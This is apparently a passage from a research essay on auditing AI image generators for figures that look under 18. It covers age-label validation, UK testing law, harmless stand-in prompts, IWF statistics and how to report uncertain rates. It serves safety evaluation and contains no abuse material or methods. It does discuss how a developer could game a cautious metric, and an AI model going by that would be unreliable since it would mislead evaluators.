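Self-reported data avoid guessing and are the natural choice for studying how a system treats its users. Schumann and colleagues note that they are expensive to collect and usually come with clean, posed pictures. They also can't cover synthetic figures directly, so *Bias at the End of the Score* compares each generated face with photographs of people who described their own race and gender, and records which group it most resembles. This ties the categories to self-description, but each label is still a judgement about appearance, made by software.

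An evaluator can take the group from the request instead of guessing it from the image. Castleman and Korolova did this when they asked generators for Black and White girls and compared how old the figures looked. But this method doesn't measure whom a generator draws when the user doesn't name a race.

Mucher and colleagues put occupations, places and surnames in their requests because US courts have long accepted these as indirect evidence of discrimination. They still needed Gemini to label each figure's race to compare the results with the census. An audit that uses such proxies in its requests therefore still depends on perceived labels.

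One of their measurements did not require anyone to decide what race the figures were. They turned each face into a list of numbers and compared how similar the faces were within one request and between requests. For Imagen 4 Fast, faces generated for the surnames "Nguyen" and "Kim" were unusually alike, with average similarity about 0.24 higher within a surname than between surnames. The score shows that the generator draws less varied people for some names, but someone still has to look at the pictures to find out whether they share an age, a hairstyle or a stereotype.

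## Checking labels and reporting the remaining doubt

Before publishing the share of pictures that show minors, an evaluator needs to know how often the labellers misjudge age. The most direct check is to give them photographs of real people whose dates of birth are on file and count the mistakes. Some doubt will remain, and the evaluator should report how much alongside the published figure.

### Building a validation sample

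Suppose an evaluator wants to check the people who labelled the wine-glass pictures, including the woman at the party. The check could run as follows:

1. Collect ordinary, clothed photographs of people with a recorded age. Adults in their early twenties can supply dated pictures of themselves as teenagers and consent to their use. Age should be recorded to the month, because someone who has just turned seventeen is easier to label than someone a week short of eighteen.
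2. Choose mostly people aged 15 to 21, where labels go wrong most often. Add some younger children and older adults, so that raters don't come to treat every face as a close call.
3. Include similar numbers of each sex and ethnic group at every age. If most of the seventeen-year-olds were white girls and most of the nineteen-year-olds were Black men, nobody could separate the effect of age from the effect of group.
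4. Mix the photographs into the queue of generated pictures, using the same labellers, the same form and a different random order for each rater. Don't tell the raters which pictures have a recorded age.
5. Calculate the share of people labelled "minor" at each age and in each group.

Existing datasets are often no use for this. Kireev and colleagues point out that some public face datasets give ages only in bands such as 10–19 or 15–20, which include both minors and adults.

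The evaluator needs a large sample to get separate figures for small groups. With 100 seventeen-year-old girls from one ethnic group, an observed error rate of 31% is uncertain by about nine percentage points either way, and with 25 girls by about 18 points. Covering seven years of age, two sexes and four ethnic groups with 100 people in each combination would take 5,600 people. A smaller project could fit a smooth curve through the results for neighbouring ages, which needs fewer people at each age.

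The photographs should also resemble the test pictures in ways that might affect a rater's guess about age. A glass of wine suggests an adult, so some of the people photographed should hold similar glasses filled with juice. But when a test concerns sexual content, it would be wrong to put photographs of real teenagers in the same queue as the test pictures. The evaluator then has to hold separate sessions, and raters may behave differently when they know the pictures are only a check.

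Because so many people in the sample are near 18, the evaluator has to weight the rates for each age to match the mix of ages in the test batch before using them in the Rogan–Gladen correction. For generated figures, the evaluator has to estimate even that mix by eye.

### From photographs to generated figures

Error rates measured on photographs may not hold for generated figures, even after weighting. A real person's face, body and sken have all aged for the same number of years, but a generator can combine a rounded jaw with an adult's skin. The Internet Watch Foundation suggests in *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* that some generators may have trouble reproducing the physical signs of early puberty. If so, raters who rely on those signs will make different mistakes on generated figures than on photographs.

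Stylised figures differ even more from photographs. Kireev and colleagues cite a study of 980 faces from children's book illustrations, in which age-estimation software trained on human faces performed worse than it should. A cartoon adult may have large eyes, a feature that helps people recognise real children.

A check can also go out of date. The IWF's analysts used to recognise many generated images by their overly polished look, but found in 2025 that this no longer worked because many images were now grainy and badly lit. A labeller tested on polished images from an older generator might do worse on these.

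A second sample can cover part of the gap. The evaluator generates several hundred harmless pictures of clothed people, has 100 ordinary viewers judge the apparent age of the person in each one, and compares the labellers' answers with the viewers'. This measures how well the labellers judge apparent age rather than recorded age, so the evaluator should publish the two sets of error rates separately.

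### Who may look at the images

Readers who doubt a published rate might want to label the images themselves. They can do that with pictures of people drinking wine, but usually not with sexual images. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, is illegal in the UK. If a developer sent the test images to a sceptical professor, both could therefore be committing an offence.

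The same law affects the test itself. In Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told the House of Lords that testers could be prosecuted if their tests produced illegal images. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source as reports* (2025), went further and said that developers "can't carry out safety testing" for this reason. Hanson's *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments for Lords* (2025), sent the same day, says more carefully that companies are legally blocked from such testing "or face significant legal risk".

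Parliament responded with section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test whether technology can produce prohibited material. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, allow the minister to suspend or withdraw it, provide for fees, and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable with a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations.

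In late November 2026, the power to create the testing defence existed but apparently had not been used. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 Work packages before Parliament* listed only one set of regulations under the Act, on reports of intimate images, and none on testing. Nobody can rely on the defence until regulations take effect. The government had said that developers and charities such as the IWF could become authorised testers, and that a group of experts would help design safeguards to prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

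Even a working scheme might not let outsiders check a published rate. The Home Office describes the defence as "narrow and voluntary", and the IWF points out that no law requires companies to test their models before release or to share the results. An authorised company could therefore run a test and publish only one percentage. The Act covers activities "in connection with" testing, which could include a second round of labelling, but the labellers would presumably need authorisation too. The defence may not protect someone who relabels images collected from a social network, since that person would be studying what users had made rather than testing a model.

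The defence can also cover only a list of offences, which includes the 1978 and 2009 offences but not the new one concerning people who seem to be under 16 or pretending to be. That offence has a separate defence of "legitimate reason", and the minister can add offences to the list.

US law offers testers less protection, and there appears to be no federal scheme like the British one. The federal definition, which includes realistic computer-generated images, contains no exception for testing. A separate defence to possession protects someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the authorities. That might help a tester who produced a single image by accident, but not a tester who needed hundreds to estimate a rate.

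Courts in the US and Britain may treat the same synthetic image differently. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) discusses one such divide. An international team therefore can't assume that images one member may lawfully hold are lawful for another to receive.

Some checking is possible without sharing illegal images. The evaluator can publish the validation results, the labelling instructions and every rater's anonymised age estimates, so that readers can apply their own cut-off or tie-break rule. Once the British scheme is working, an authorised body could relabel a random sample on the developer's premises and publish how often its labels matched the originals. Readers would still have to trust that body's judgement, but they would no longer be relying on the company's alone.

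### Harmless stand-ins

Researchers can also replace the prohibited content with something harmless. In their study of filtered training data, Creţu and colleagues measured how easily image generators could draw "a child wearing glasses". They ruled out real abuse material for ethical and legal reasons, and chose glasses because eyewear, like nudity, can affect whether viewers recognise someone as a child. Raters judged whether each picture showed a child with glasses, how old the child looked and whether the picture was photorealistic.

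This stand-in is useful for studying age labels because viewers seldom disagree about whether someone is wearing glasses, whereas Creţu and colleagues describe "sexually explicit conduct" as hard to define. Most disagreement about the labels should therefore be about age. Outsiders can also lawfully view and relabel the pictures.

Filtering changed how old the generated children looked as well as how often they appeared. Generators trained without most pictures of children could still produce a child with glasses, but for ordinary requests they produced children who looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered generators. This shift can move figures into the age range where labels are least reliable, so some of the measured benefit of filtering could come from raters mistaking older-looking children for adults.

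The success rate for a stand-in does not measure how vulnerable a generator is to producing abuse images. A commercial generator may have filters that block sexual content but allow a child in glasses, so the stand-in could make a well-protected system look unsafe. It could also miss a weakness that appears only with sexual content. Glasses and nudity may also affect age judgements differently. Creţu and colleagues counted sunglasses as eyewear, and Thorley found that sunglasses made men's ages harder to judge. Nudity removes the cues that clothes give.

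Stand-ins are more useful for comparing two versions of one generator, which is how Creţu and colleagues used theirs. To test age alone, an evaluator could ask the generator for pictures of clothed 21-year-olds and count how many look under 18. An evaluator doesn't need a stand-in for a picture of a minor drinking wine, because they can keep and share the picture even though a company's policy prohibits it.

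### How much real material lies near 18

Doubt about seventeen-year-olds matters most when many of the people counted look about that age. The IWF's figures for 2025 suggest that much of the AI-generated abuse material it finds shows far younger children. It assessed 4,586 realistic AI-generated images as criminal, and the most common age group was 7 to 10, at 44%. For 180 of these images, the IWF recorded only severity, not age, because they combine several smaller pictures. Excluding those, the 7–10 group contains roughly 1,900 images.

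These children are so far below 18 that correcting for ordinary errors in judging age would not make them adults. Someone who rejects every label of "seventeen" still has to accept nearly all of the 1,900.

The IWF's figures for AI-generated and other images together give a rough idea of how many images show children closer to 18. *Taking Action to Help Older Teens* reports that children aged 14 to 17 appeared in 56,179 (17%) of the 330,798 images in which staff could classify every child. If the share were the same among AI-generated images, and every one of those teenagers were really an adult, the count of 4,586 would fall to about 3,800. Assuming that they were all adults is far harsher than any measured error rate supports.

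The share nearest the cut-off seems to be smaller still. According to IWF's *Analysis by age*, the youngest child was 16 or 17 in 2,010 reports in 2024. That is about 0.7% of the year's reports, since the government's factsheet implies a total of about 291,000. A report is a web page, which may hold many images.

But these shares cover only the images that the IWF could confirm as criminal. A picture of a seventeen-year-old girl who looks nineteen may never be counted unless somebody knows who she is. IWF's *Ages of Children Identified* says that older children's ages are hard to judge and that a police database helps to confirm them. The 2,010 reports were 67% more than the year before, and the IWF doesn't know whether there was more material or the police had confirmed more ages.

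A wholly synthetic seventeen-year-old will never appear in a database of victims, so synthetic figures of doubtful age may be even more likely to be left out of the count. This could partly explain why the AI-generated images in the count show younger children than the other images, where the largest group is aged 11 to 13. It could also be true, as the IWF suggests, that younger children are easier to generate.

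The finding that 7 to 10 is the largest group is also less certain than the finding that these are children. An assessor who takes a ten-year-old for eleven puts the image in the next group. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* describes a team of 14 assessors who record ages. If they shared a tendency to guess slightly high or low, many images could end up in the wrong group without any estimate coming near 18.

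The choice of what to count can reverse a trend. Between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, the IWF's reports of AI-generated material rose from 199 to 426, but the number of images and videos in them fell from 6,459 to 5,560. Images of children under three rose from 5 to 92. The IWF warns that creators sometimes make large sets showing the same child, so the 92 images could represent only a few invented children.

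These figures describe what people made, shared and reported, not how often a particular generator draws minors. An evaluator who requests pictures of young adults will get many more boundary cases than the IWF's figures would suggest, and needs to report them.

### Reporting one evaluation

Suppose an evaluator sends an image generator 1,040 requests for pictures of young adults drinking wine at a party. The company's filters block 40 requests, and the other 1,000 each produce one picture of one person. Twenty raters estimate the age in years of the person in each picture. The evaluator calls a picture a clear case if at least 16 of the 20 estimates are below 18, a clear non-case if at most four are, and a boundary case otherwise. The evaluator can also apply an age cut-off of 16 to the same estimates.

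| | Looks under 18 | Looks under 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 24 | 9 |
| Boundary cases | 61 | 22 |
| Clear non-cases | 915 | 969 |
| Lower rate: clear cases only | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| Upper rate: clear and boundary cases | 8.5% | 3.1% |
| Rate under the tie-break rule | 5.3% | 1.9% |

The tie-break rule counts a figure as a minor when at least 10 of the 20 raters do, so an even split counts as "minor". The evaluator chose this rule before anyone saw the pictures. Otherwise, the evaluator could have picked whichever rule gave the main result they preferred.

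The report would also say who the raters were. Here, 60 people aged 19 to 67 from four countries, 31 of them women and none with forensic training, each judged about 330 pictures without seeing the requests. For 6 of the 100 eighteen-year-olds in the validation sample, at least 16 of 20 raters thought the person was a minor, so even a "clear case" can be an adult if the person is real.

The lower and upper rates show how much the result depends on the boundary cases, but they don't include sampling error. With only 1,000 pictures, the true lower rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 3.5%, and the true upper rate from about 6.9% to 10.4%. The two rates also don't account for any bias that all 20 raters share, which could make a boundary case look like a clear one.

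The range also shows which comparisons the data can support. If a second generator had a lower rate of 3% and an upper rate of 6%, the evaluator couldn't say which was safer, because the answer would depend on the tie-break rule for boundary cases. If its lower rate were 15%, it would be worse than the first under any such rule, unless the labellers made different errors on its figures.

### Objections to publishing the doubt

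One objection to publishing the lower rate is that a company will probably quote it and ignore the rest. A spokesperson for the wine-glass generator could say that only 2.4% of its pictures clearly showed minors, and a headline might repeat that. But the company would then be accepting that there were 24 clear violations. If the evaluator had published only the 5.3% rate, the company could have shown reporters a few figures who look 22 and cast doubt on the whole count. The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a similar precaution with Grok's images by counting only people who clearly looked under 18.

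The objection is stronger when the lower rate is close to zero and most of the harm involves older teenagers. A report that gave only the lower rate would then hide that harm. Publishing both rates together, with the tie-break result as the headline figure, makes the harm harder to hide, but a company could still quote the rates selectively.

Treating every doubtful figure as a minor may be a sensible rule for blocking pictures, but it makes progress hard to measure, so accuracy still matters when evaluators are cautious. A company judged on the cautious rate alone could improve its result more by making its adults look older than by no longer drawing children. If the company retrained the generator and eliminated all 24 clear cases, the cautious rate would fall only from 8.5% to 6.1%. If it instead made the adults look slightly older, so that 50 of the 61 boundary cases became clear non-cases,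 the rate would fall to 3.5%, although the generator would still draw all 24 clear cases.

A cautious labeling rule also depends on how accurately raters judge age. The rule must set how far above 18 a figure has to look to count as an adult, and a two-year margin may protect one group well but miss many minors in another group whose ages raters overestimate. Checking whether the margin is wide enough requires photographs with recorded ages.
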